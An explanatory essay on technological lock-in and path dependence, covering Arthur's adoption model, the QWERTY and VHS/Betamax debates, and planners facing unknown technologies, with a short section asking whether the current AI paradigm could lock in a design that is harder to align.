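# Technological Lock-in and Path Dependence: Reactors, Computers and the Choice of AI Paradigm

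## What do path dependence and lock-in mean?

Technological lock-in occurs when people keep choosing one technology largely because so many others already have, and ordinary incentives no longer change their choice. It is the best-known result of path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. The Stanford economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David gave these ideas their modern form in the 1980s. Economists and historians have argued over them ever since, in cases ranging from the typewriter keyboard to the light-water reactors in most nuclear power stations.

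*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with the example of an island where cars all arrive at about the same time. There is no rule about which side of the road to use, and drivers have no initial preference, but the benefit of using either side rises with the share of drivers already using it. At first the proportions fluctuate. Then one side happens to get far enough ahead that the remaining drivers choose it too, and from then on everyone drives on that side.

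Arthur noticed four things about this outcome. First, the winning side need not be the better one. If the island's worst bends were a little safer for cars on the left, a chance early lead for the right would still make the right win. Second, the outcome is hard to change. A small payment will not persuade a single driver to switch sides and drive into oncoming traffic, so a government that wants a change needs some other means, perhaps a decree that moves everybody on the same night. Third, an observer could not have predicted the side, even knowing exactly what every driver wanted and could do. Fourth, a few drivers' reactions, the timing of some traffic lights or a dog running into the road may decide the outcome. Looking back, it would be hard to say which of these did it, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the winning side won because it was better.

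Arthur called such causes "small events", meaning events or conditions that the person modelling the situation doesn't know about. Someone who knew about every dog and every traffic light could in principle have worked out the answer.

He also admitted that the example is artificial. Left and right are about equally good, so the island illustrates rigidity and unpredictability very clearly but barely illustrates inefficiency. The contested part of the theory is whether real markets settle on the worse option. Arthur tried to show how they could with a formal model in which buyers choose between two technologies.

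### The exact meanings

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, some of them due to chance, can have an important influence on where it ends. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) gives a stricter definition, in which a path-dependent process is a random process whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its own history.

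As a fair coin is tossed more times, the share of heads approaches one half, whatever the first ten tosses gave. Probability theorists call processes like this ergodic, meaning that early accidents average out. A simple path-dependent process starts with one red and one blue ball in an urn. Each turn, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The share of red also settles down, but at a level that differs from one run to the next and depends most on the first few draws. David used a scheme of this kind to describe typists choosing, one after another, which keyboard to learn, where each choice of a layout raises the odds that the next typist will choose it too.

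In the simple urn, both colours can persist. Path dependence alone therefore does not produce a single winner, but stronger feedback does. David cited a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues showing that if the advantage of being ahead grows without bound, one colour's share approaches 100 percent, though nobody can say at the start which colour it will be.

Lock-in means arriving at such an end state. In David's definition, a system locks in when it enters a "trapping region" around a stable equilibrium, which it can leave only if an outside force or shock changes the system. The people inside may each be content to carry on as they are, even if all of them would be happier if they switched to something else together. David's example of an outside shock is microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine the rules that governed the American telephone industry, a process that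 ended in the break-up of AT&T.

On this definition, lock-in may be to the best available option, to one that is as good as any other, or to one that everybody regrets. Critics of the theory use the word more narrowly. In an article on the legal reference site FindLaw, it means lock-in to something bad, "or at least a lock-out of something better". Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the economists who have argued hardest against path dependence, go further on David's reading. They define lock-in as a situation in which everyone knows that a collective switch would be worthwhile, even after all the costs of arranging it. David objected that rational people in that position would simply switch, so this definition makes lock-in almost impossible. His objection seems right, and the neutral definition also leaves open whether the technology that prevailed is worse, which needs separate evidence.

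### Why a lead grows, and why it holds

Unlike in the island example, returns in textbook markets mostly diminish. Arthur points out in *Increasing Returns* that Norway has only so many good sites for hydroelectric dams. Once power companies have used them, hydroelectricity becomes more expensive and ends up sharing the market with oil. With increasing returns to adoption, the more a technology has spread, the more the next adopter gains from choosing it. Arthur's examples are Facebook against Myspace and Google against Yahoo. Economists had long known about such markets but not how to analyze them. Alfred Marshall observed in 1890 that the market would go to whichever firm first got a good start, but he could not say which firm that would be. Journals were not enthusiastic about Arthur's own paper at first, and four leading ones rejected it over six years.

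Increasing returns can come from learning by using, in which a technology improves as people build and operate it. In Arthur's example, supersonic aircraft improved quickly once actual designs had spent time in the air. Increasing returns can also come from network effects, in which each user gains more as the number of other users grows. A railway company gains from laying its track to the same width as its neighbours' because trains can then run from one line to the next, and it gains more when more neighbours use that width.

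The two affect later judgments of the result differently. Track does not improve when more companies lay it, but an aircraft design does improve over thousands of flights. Comparing that design with a rival that never flew therefore shows little about which would have been better after equal time in the air.

For why a lead holds, the usual starting point is David's account of the keyboard. In the late 1880s typists began to learn touch typing, and the new method grew up around the Remington company's machine, whose top row of letters begins QWERTY. David found three conditions in the system that resulted:

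- **Technical interrelatedness**, or parts that must fit together. A typewriter was worth little to an office without a typist whose fingers knew its layout. The office owned the machine and the typist owned the skill, so neither could change layouts alone.
- **Economies of scale**, or gains from common use. Every office that bought a QWERTY machine gave the next typist a reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave the next office a reason to buy one.
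- **Quasi-irreversibility of investment**, or spending that is hard to undo. A typist who had learned one layout could not cheaply learn another.

The last of these led manufacturers to fit machines to typists. New mechanisms were freeing typewriters from any particular arrangement of keys, so the cost of converting machines fell while the cost of converting typists rose. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers that used other mechanisms began to offer QWERTY as an option. The time and wages a typist would have lost by relearning are an example of a switching cost, the cost to an adopter of leaving one technology for another. The upright machine with four rows of QWERTY keys, which the trade called "the Universal", had become a dominant design, the design on which most producers and users of a kind of product have settled. Economists still dispute whether a better layout lost out, but the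 three conditions would have held QWERTY in place even if it had been the best layout available.

Railway gauge shows more plainly why the conditions work together. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in an encyclopedia article on path dependence, describes how the engineer George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways near Newcastle where he had worked. Over half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have favoured a broader one. The gauge has outlasted all of Stephenson's equipment because railways almost never replace their track and trains at the same time, so new trains have to fit the old track and new track has to fit the old trains. A company that replaced both at once would still have to persuade its neighbours to do the same.

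All of this takes time to build up, so there can be a window, a period in which a feasible intervention can still change which technology prevails. David estimates that the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and he dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s, so the window for keyboards was perhaps fifteen years. Steering is deliberate action to change which technology prevails. For instance, a manufacturer steers when it sells below cost to its first buyers to build up a lead. The problem with steering early is that people know too little about the alternatives. As Puffert notes, David had already argued in the 1980s that lock-in can happen too quickly, before anyone knows what returns the different paths would have brought.

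### The vocabulary of AI

Nearly all the AI systems in question are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units in layers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes, so programmers do not write its rules by hand. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. Developers build one in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from an immense body of examples, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine it with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for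 desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The reward can come from people's judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. In the same report, alignment means how far an AI system tends to act as people intend and to respect their values and norms. The people in question may be its developer, its users or society as a whole.

Most of the leading models are transformers, a neural-network architecture introduced in 2017. A mechanism called attention lets a transformer give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. An AI paradigm is the combination of model architecture, training method and mode of use that most AI researchers take for granted at a given time. Today that is roughly a transformer that developers pretrain on enormous datasets, refine with reinforcement learning,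 and deploy as a chat assistant or as an agent that uses software tools on its own. These parts can change separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from making models bigger, and the transformer stayed in place throughout.

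People concerned with AI safety ask about lock-in because the paradigm that becomes dominant for its capabilities could turn out to be harder to align than one that researchers neglected. If so, increasing returns might make it too hard to switch to the safer approach before anyone had developed it enough to learn that it was safer.

### Two other uses of the word

Writers on AI also use "lock-in" for things that have little to do with the choice of a technical design. Philosophers who write about the long-run future often mean the lock-in of values or political power, in which one ideology or ruling group stays dominant for a very long time. The standard worry is a dictatorship that uses AI for surveillance and enforcement and so never falls. Such a regime could replace one kind of AI with another several times and still stay in power.

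Other writers use "lock-in" to mean people's dependence on AI systems. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses "AI lock-in" for heavy reliance that erodes human skills and leaves individuals and whole countries exposed if the systems fail or become unavailable. There is some evidence for the loss of skill. In a 2025 study described in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies saw their detection rate for precancerous lesions drop from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the extreme case "passive loss of control", in which broad reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions undermines human control.

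A hospital in that position would depend on AI just as much if its supplier replaced the transformer with another architecture. But this dependence can add to the lock-in of a particular design. If the hospital has built its procedures and staff training around the typical behavior and errors of one kind of system, it has more to redo when it switches to another kind.

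## How can the worse of two technologies win when every adopter chooses sensibly?

Arthur answered this with a model in which people choose between two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He presented it in the 1983 working paper and again in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). IIASA, the research institute near Vienna that issued the working paper, says he rewrote it 14 times between the two versions.

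### Two technologies and two types of adopter

Technologies A and B both improve on the outdated equipment everyone still uses, and nobody owns either of them. Each person keeps the old equipment until it wears out, then has to choose A or B at once and stay with it. People know exactly what each technology would pay them at that moment and take the one that pays more.

Adopters come in two types, R and S, in equal numbers. When neither technology has any adopters, R-types get more from A and S-types get more from B, perhaps because their circumstances or attitudes to risk differ. Both types get more from a technology the more people have already adopted it. An observer knows all this, but not the dates on which people's old equipment will wear out, which are the model's "small events". To the observer, adopters seem to arrive in random order, and the next one is equally likely to be either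 type.

The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real technology.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 6 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S-type | 5 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 7 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |

With these numbers, A is the better technology for the population as a whole. The average payoff would start at 7.5 if everyone used A and at 6.5 if everyone used B, and adoption adds the same amount to both. S-types would still prefer that everyone used B, so "better" here means that R-types gain more from A than S-types lose.

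### When adopters give up their favourite

An R-type starts out 4 better off with A than with B. Each adopter by whom B leads takes 0.5 off that advantage, so at a lead of 8 for B the R-type is indifferent, and at a lead of 9 B pays more. An S-type starts out only 2 better off with B, so A pays an S-type more as soon as A leads by 5. (At an exact tie, assume that people stay with their natural favourite.)

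The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let G be the amount by which R-types naturally prefer A, and H the amount by which S-types naturally prefer B. Let r and s be what each additional adopter of a technology adds to its payoff for an R-type and an S-type. If A leads by d adopters (negative when B is ahead), an R-type gains G + r × d by choosing A over B, and an S-type gains s × d − H. R-types choose B when d falls below −G/r, and S-types choose A when d rises above H/s. In the illustration these thresholds are −8 and 4, and since adopters come in whole numbers, they begin to do so at −9 and 5.

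Between the thresholds, every R-type takes A and every S-type takes B, so A's lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. Once A leads by 5, every later adopter takes A whatever their type, because each adoption increases the lead. The same happens for B at a lead of 9. These two points are absorbing barriers, meaning that the walk cannot come back after reaching one. With an endless line of adopters, the walk reaches one of the barriers with probability 1, so A and B cannot share the market indefinitely.

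The order of arrival can determine which technology people adopt. Suppose the first fourteen adopters are five R-types and nine S-types. If the R-types all come first, A leads by 5 when the first S-type arrives, and all fourteen take A. If the S-types come first instead, B leads by 9 when the first R-type arrives, and all fourteen take B.

### The chance that each technology wins

We can find A's chance of winning by treating A as the gambler in LibreTexts' *Gamblers Ruin*, who bets one dollar at a time until he has either lost everything or reached a target. A is ruined when B leads by 9 and reaches its target when A leads by 5.

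Let p(d) be the probability that A eventually wins when its lead is d. The next adopter raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability, so

p(d) = ½ p(d + 1) + ½ p(d − 1).

Each value of p is the average of its two neighbours, so p rises by the same amount at every step. It goes from 0 at d = −9 to 1 at d = 5, which is 14 steps, so each step adds 1/14. The market starts at d = 0, nine steps above the bottom, so A's chance of winning is 9/14, or about 64 percent. B, the worse technology for the population as a whole, wins the other 36 percent of the time. On average, the market reaches one of the two ends after 9 × 5 = 45 adopters.

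Without the rounding to whole adopters, the general result is that A wins with probability

(G/r) ÷ (G/r + H/s) = sG ÷ (sG + rH).

For the illustration this gives 2/3. The exact figure is slightly lower because rounding moves each barrier one adopter further out.

When the two types are not equally common, the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A's chance of winning in the illustration as (1 − q⁹) ÷ (1 − q¹⁴), where q is the number of S-types arriving for each R-type. If 60 percent of adopters are S-types, q is 1.5 and A wins only about 13 percent of the time. A still has the higher average starting payoff, 7.0 against 6.6, because R-types care much more about the difference. But each S-type moves the random walk towards B, and the strength of the R-types' preference affects only the position of the barriers.

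Nobody in the model makes a mistake. An R-type who arrives when B leads by 9 gets more from B than from A. But each S-type who adopted B earlier made it more attractive to everyone who came later, including people who would have been better off if that S-type had chosen A. The S-type had no reason to take this into account.

Reversing the result also becomes steadily more expensive. When B has just reached its lead of 9, a payment of a little over 0.5 would persuade the next R-type to choose A. After another hundred adopters, the payment would have to be more than 50.5. Arthur called the outcome inflexible, meaning that a subsidy of any fixed size stops working if it comes late enough.

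Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than his random line of adopters. People choose a technology that suits the conditions of the day, and then the conditions change. In the illustration, five R-types followed only by S-types are enough to give A the market for good, even though every later adopter would be better off if the same number of people had adopted B. His examples of sound early choices that became a burden were the programming language FORTRAN, the narrow gauge of British railways and the American colour television system.

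### When all adopters are alike

A market can settle on the worse technology even when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose that A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and B is worth 8 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first adopter compares 10 with 8 and takes A. The next compares 10.1 with 8 and also takes A. B never gets an adopter, so it never improves.

| Number of adopters | Total payoff if all choose A | Total payoff if all choose B |
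|---|---|---|
| 10 | 104.5 | 93.5 |
| 21 | 231 | 231 |
| 22 | 243.1 | 245.3 |
| 100 | 1,495 | 2,285 |

If all N adopters chose B, their total payoff would exceed what they would get from all choosing A by 0.1 × N × (N − 1) − 2N. This difference is zero at 21 adopters, then positive and growing from the 22nd on. But each of the first ten adopters would be worse off with B, so they choose A.

Arthur attributed the failure to a missing market. The hundredth adopter gets 19.9 from A but would have got 37.7 from B if the 99 earlier adopters had chosen it, and so would have been willing to pay the first ten to start with B. The two groups can't make this deal because the later adopters are not yet present when the early ones choose.

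Chance plays no part in this case. An observer who knew the payoffs could predict the result, and changing the order in which adopters choose would not alter it. So a market can lock in to a worse technology without path dependence in the strict sense.

### Constant and diminishing returns

If a technology's payoff doesn't depend on how many others have adopted it, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead of one technology over the other still fluctuates, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adopters. With 10,000 adopters, the lead is typically about 100, which puts A's market share within about half a percentage point of an even split.

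Now suppose that in the two-type illustration, each adoption of a technology lowers its payoff by 0.5, as might happen with hydroelectric dams when the good sites run out. R-types switch to B when A is too far ahead, and S-types switch to A when B is. The barriers now push the random walk back, so A can never lead by more than 9 adoptions, nor B by more than 5. As the market grows, each technology's share again approaches one half.

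Arthur compared the three cases by whether the outcome is efficient and whether policy and prediction work. He counted an outcome as efficient if adopters never passed over an option that would have given higher returns than the one they took.

| Returns to adoption | A's lead over B | Long-run market | Always efficient? | Small subsidies always affect later choices? | Predictable shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
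| Constant | Wanders, but becomes negligible relative to the market | Half each | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diminishing | Stays between two limits | Half each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | Crosses a barrier and then grows without end | All A or all B | No | No | No |

### A planner who has to experiment

A planner who knew all the figures and expected more than 21 adopters could solve the problem in the second illustration by having everyone adopt B. In *Tortoises and Hares* (1991), the economist Robin Cowan asked how well a central authority would do if it controlled every adoption but did not know which technology was better.

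Mathematicians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. A player who picks the machine that looks best earns money now but learns nothing about the others.

A planner can go wrong without making an error, as a small example shows. Suppose the planner has to build eight plants one after another. Design X works six times out of ten. Design Y is new, and the planner thinks it equally likely that Y works eight times out of ten or only twice. Y's expected success rate is therefore 50 percent, so using it for the first plant lowers the expected number of working plants by a tenth. Trying Y first is still worthwhile, because if the plant works, the planner's estimate for Y rises to 68 percent and Y becomes the better choice for the remaining seven.

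If the plant fails, the probability that Y is the good design falls from one half to one fifth, and Y's expected success rate falls to 32 percent. Building another Y plant instead of an X plant would then reduce the expected number of working plants by 0.28. In return, the planner would have at most a one-in-five chance of discovering that Y is good, which would add 0.2 expected working plants for each of the six plants left. The expected gain is therefore at most 0.24, which is less than the loss, so the planner returns to X permanently.

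But even if Y is the better design, it fails its first trial one time in five. The planner then abandons it and never learns of the mistake, because nobody builds Y again. A planner with more plants to build would give Y more chances, which lowers the risk. But a planner who gives less weight to more distant years always runs some risk, because they give up after some number of failures in a row, and a good design can fail that many times by bad luck.

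In Cowan's model each use also improves the technology, so experience with X makes a return to Y less attractive. He found that central control raises the expected value of all the adoptions together compared with a free market, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it need not be the best. His thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, adds that without increasing returns a central authority can never know that it has dropped a technology for good, presumably because bad results with the one in use could always make it switch back. With increasing returns, the authority eventually knows that it will use only one from then on. The thesis conjectures, with evidence from simulations but no proof, that stronger learning effects make this happen sooner and make the inferior technology more likely to win. If so, an early mistake is most likely to last with the technologies that improve fastest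 with use.

A person can get stuck with a worse technology even when there are no other adopters. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, modelled a single person who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. Each technology has a maximum productivity, so in the long run the person can improve only by switching to better ones. Each switch temporarily reduces the person's expertise, and a bigger technological leap reduces it more. The prospect of this loss can be enough to keep the person from switching.

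### Where the result stops holding

Arthur pointed out that the market can remain shared if returns level off. Suppose that in the two-type illustration each technology stops improving after six adopters, so adoption adds at most 3 to its payoff. An R-type can then never get more than 9 from B, so R-types always take A. An S-type can get at most 8 from A and gets 8 from B once B has two adopters, so from then on S-types always take B. A takes the whole market only if it pulls far enough ahead before B has two adopters, which happens about 7 percent of the time. Otherwise both technologies survive. Whether a real technology is still improving with use, and by how much, therefore matters more than whether it once did.

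Lock-in also needs increasing returns to continue. In *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008) simulated a version of the model in which preferences follow a bell curve, so that most people lean only slightly towards one technology. They switched off the increasing returns at different points and concluded that there is no lock-in without further returns to stabilise it. Lock-in from network effects therefore seems more fragile than lock-in from learning by using, because a network loses its value when its users leave, whereas engineers' improvements to a design mostly remain.

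The more serious restriction is that Arthur's adopters cannot wait or bargain, and that nobody owns the technologies. Suppose a company owned B in the second illustration. It would have to pay the first adopter a little over 2 to choose B, the second a little over 1.7, and so on down to about 0.2 for the seventh. The eighth would choose B without payment, because B would then yield 10.1 and an unused A only 10. The payments would total about 7.7, and by the hundredth adopter they would have raised the total payoff by 790. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel summarise a similar objection by Liebowitz and Margolis, that if a better path offers a profit, some entrepreneur will break the old path to get it, and that if breaking it offers no profit, the prevailing solution is the best one even when it is technically inferior.

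How much this objection weakens the model depends on whether someone owns enough of B to recover the 7.7 from later adopters and knows at the outset that B will improve three times as fast as A. Cowan's planner lacks that knowledge, and a private company usually would too. The owner of A could also pay adopters to stay with A.

Foresight does not always help either. The payoff from adopting a common standard depends on how many others will adopt it later, so believing that A will prevail is a reason to choose A, even if there is little evidence for the belief. Arthur found that rational expectations about later adopters can worsen the tendency to lock in. Adopters who could wait for B to improve face a similar problem, because B does not improve while everyone waits.

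Increasing returns and path dependence are different, although writers often treat them as one. Scott Page's *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005) uses urns to show that neither implies the other. One urn starts with one maroon and two brown balls. Drawing maroon adds a ball of each colour, while drawing brown adds two brown balls in the first round, four in the second, six in the third and so on. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, so both have increasing returns, but the urn always ends up nearly all brown. Page believes petrol cars beat steam and electric ones in this way and would do so in every rerun of history, whereas Arthur thought a small lead gained between 1896 and 1898 had decided the outcome.

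Another of Page's urns starts with one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball, and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so none of them has increasing returns. But if red and maroon count as one colour, and green and brown as another, this is the simple urn that David used for his typists, and the long-run shares of the two combined colours depend on the early draws.

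Page would not call David's urn path-dependent. The next draw depends on how many balls of each colour came out before, not on their order, and he coined the term "phat" dependence for this. Adoptions in Arthur's model work the same way, because each newcomer looks only at the current lead. The order in which adopters arrive still matters, because it affects which technology each one chooses.

Page argues that the real source of path dependence is that choosing one thing gets in the way of choosing another. He imagined a salesperson who keeps offering five people typewriters with either of two keyboard layouts, at a price of 5. A machine is worth 2 × i to person i, plus 2 for each machine with that layout already sold. Persons 3, 4 and 5 will buy even if no one else has, and their purchases raise the value enough for the other two to buy as well. Everyone ends up with one machine of each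 kind, whatever the order of the sales, even though both layouts have increasing returns. The order begins to matter if each person can buy only once, as in Arthur's model.

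## Do markets really settle on worse designs?

Arthur's model shows that a market can settle on the worse of two technologies, but not how often that happens. Economists have argued about this mostly through two famous cases in which the worse product supposedly won: the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video format, which beat Betamax. The claim about VHS was probably wrong, and the claim about QWERTY was much too strong.

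### David's case against QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, was by David's count the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter. In his machine, metal bars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see the result. When a bar stuck near the printing point, every further keystroke printed the same letter again, and the typist didn't notice until lifting the carriage. Sholes tried to reduce the jams by moving the keys out of alphabetical order. Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873. They put the R in the top row so that a salesman could quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

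Two later machines without typebars, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, first came with the "Ideal" keyboard. Its home row was DHIATENSOR, ten letters that are enough to spell over 70 percent of English words. The makers of both machines eventually offered QWERTY anyway, which David attributed to the feedback between offices and typists.

David also thought that QWERTY was a worse layout than the one August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, designed with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. He concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system", and that decentralised decisions had kept it there.

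### The typing trials

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of the article published in the magazine Reason, describes their search for the Navy report. After several national libraries failed to find it, Liebowitz and Margolis located a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

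In the 1944 trial, 14 Navy typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. They began at 32 words per minute and reached 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY. They began at 29 words per minute and gained 28 percent.

The two gains are not comparable because the Navy's researchers measured them differently. Three of the QWERTY typists had scored zero at the start, so the researchers used the average of that group's first four tests as its starting speed and the average of its last four as its final speed. For the Dvorak typists they used only the first and last tests. Averaging was a reasonable way to deal with the zeros, but the researchers should have done it for both groups. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone had cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The researchers also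 didn't explain how they chose the QWERTY typists. And according to Earle Strong, who later ran his own trial, the man in charge was Dvorak, who owned the patent.

Strong carried out his trial in 1956 for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten government typists practised on Dvorak keyboards for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong. The trial was also very small, with only ten typists in each group. But two later trials found similar retraining times. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent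 faster on Dvorak after 104 hours, and typists at Oregon State University had regained 97.6 percent of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours.

These trials are useful to employers of trained typists, but they are much weaker evidence about which layout is better for beginners, who made up most typists in the 1890s. The evidence on beginners is poor. Dvorak reported that students learned his keyboard faster, but he compared pupils at a University of Chicago school with students at ordinary high schools. The two groups took different tests and had classes of different lengths.

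West (1998) is probably the cleanest comparison of the layouts themselves. Eight experienced QWERTY typists typed common pairs of letters on both keyboards and were 4.0 percent faster on Dvorak. The sample is again small, and typing pairs of letters differs from typing ordinary text, but other estimates are close. Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most, and Puffert reports that the ergonomist Donald Norman puts it at about 10 percent. Apple's advertising in the 1980s promised 20 to 40 percent.

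On these figures, trained typists have good reason to stay with QWERTY. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 4 percent faster, the typist needs another 2,500 hours at the keyboard to make up the lost time, well over a year of full-time typing. Even with a 10 percent gain, it takes 1,000 hours.

### Did QWERTY win on merit?

These trials can't settle whether the market chose badly in the 1890s, because none of them included the Ideal keyboard and the Dvorak keyboard did not yet exist. Liebowitz and Margolis looked instead at the typing contests of the day. There were many, and Remington didn't win all of them. The best known took place in Cincinnati in July 1888, when Frank McGurrin touch-typed on a Remington and beat a rival who hunted for each key on a Caligraph, a machine with another layout. In the popular story, that win secured the market for QWERTY. But in early 1889 Thomas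 Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and his companion George McBride managed 129 blindfolded. Liebowitz and Margolis inferred that rival keyboards had a fair chance and lost.

Puffert points out that David had not relied on the Cincinnati contest in this way. David thought the contest had a modest effect, which was to show that touch typing worked at a time when schools and manuals taught it only for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in effect that a manufacturer with a better keyboard could have trained typists itself. They had evidence that manufacturers were finding jobs for typists as late as 1923, but no evidence that manufacturers offered training when touch typing was new. Whether QWERTY's victory was path-dependent therefore depends largely on who taught the first touch typists, and nobody in the debate has counted them.

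Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, has found support for both sides. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay used probability theory and electronic searches to test stories about QWERTY's origins, and concluded that its development was path-dependent, as David and Arthur had argued. But in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay found that QWERTY and its relatives abroad, such as AZERTY and QWERTZ, were highly efficient at meeting users' needs and solving their machines' technical problems. Both findings can be true if the layout suited Sholes's typewriter, whose type bars jammed, and stayed in use after those bars were gone.

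### What VHS and Betamax offered buyers

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and JVC followed with the rival VHS format in 1976. Neither machine could play the other's tapes. Arthur suggested in 1990 that if Betamax was technically superior, as many people believed, the market had not reached the best outcome. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis compared what buyers got from the two formats.

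| | Betamax | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette | The size of a paperback | Larger |
| Playing time | 1 hour at launch, then 2, later 5 | 2 hours at first, then 4, later 8 |
| Picture, in four Consumer Reports reviews | Better once | Better twice (no difference in the fourth) |
| US price in 1977 | $996 from Zenith, after a cut | $1,000 from RCA |
| Main partners | Toshiba, Sanyo, Zenith | Matsushita, Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi, RCA |

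The main technical difference between Betamax and VHS was the size of the cassette. Sony wanted one that was easy to carry. Matsushita, JVC's parent company, had already failed with a recorder that held only half an hour of tape, and wanted room for a whole film. When it approached RCA about selling VHS in the United States, RCA asked for enough time to record a football game, and Matsushita had a four-hour machine working six weeks later. The larger cassette also allowed a better picture, because picture quality improves with tape speed and VHS could run its tape faster for the same playing time.

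Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA launched its VHS recorder in the summer of 1977. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax. By the middle of 1979 it was ahead by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. So the winning format was at least as good for most buyers, and it won despite Betamax's head start.

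Path dependence may still have played a part. Arthur argued that video shops stocked more films for the format with more users, which attracted further users. Puffert reports that Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (1992), found that this feedback was real but began only after VHS had a strong lead. Earlier, manufacturers and distributors had backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. Sony's first cassettes were too short for a football game, and this temporary weakness may therefore have had a permanent effect. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that VHS's larger cassette was a permanent advantage. Park, in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (2004), simulated the American market and found no critical mass beyond which the result became irreversible, which makes an accidental early lead a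 less likely explanation.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis used the video case to separate three claims that they thought economists were running together.

- **First-degree path dependence** is persistence that does no harm. A person who happens to start parting their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- **Second-degree path dependence** is regret after honest ignorance. People choose sensibly, given what they know, and later learn that something else would have been better.
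- **Third-degree path dependence** is an error that people could have remedied. Somebody knows, or could find out, that another path is better, and there is a feasible way to take it, but nobody does.

If the two video formats were equally good, VHS's victory would be first-degree path dependence. If Betamax had later become far better in a way nobody could have foreseen in 1977, it would be second-degree. It would be third-degree if most buyers had preferred Betamax from the start but each bought VHS because they didn't know the others felt the same.

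Only third-degree path dependence shows that a market failed, and it requires a "feasible" alternative, meaning one worth the cost of organising the change. If getting every owner of a video recorder to switch would cost more than the switch is worth, then on this view they should keep what they have.

Liebowitz and Margolis gave several reasons to expect that markets rarely settle on worse designs. For this to happen, someone must know which technology is better but fail to profit from that knowledge, even though they could buy the rights cheaply and promote it. Other adopters must also know only their own immediate payoff. If they know that payoffs rise with adoption, they will want to wait for others to go first. Something then has to attract the first adopters, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it can also steer them to the better technology.

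Liebowitz and Margolis use the example of two towns that become more attractive to companies as more companies move in. They took the figures from Arthur, whose payoffs over a hundred adoptions rise from 10 to 19 for technology A and from 4 to 31 for technology B. If the technologies are treated as towns, A is worth a total of 1,450 to a hundred companies and B is worth 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, apparently because they counted one step too many.) The landowner in each town can subsidise the first companies and recover the money in rent from later ones, but B's landowner has more to gain and can outbid A's. Patents and copyrights give the owner of a technology the same opportunity.

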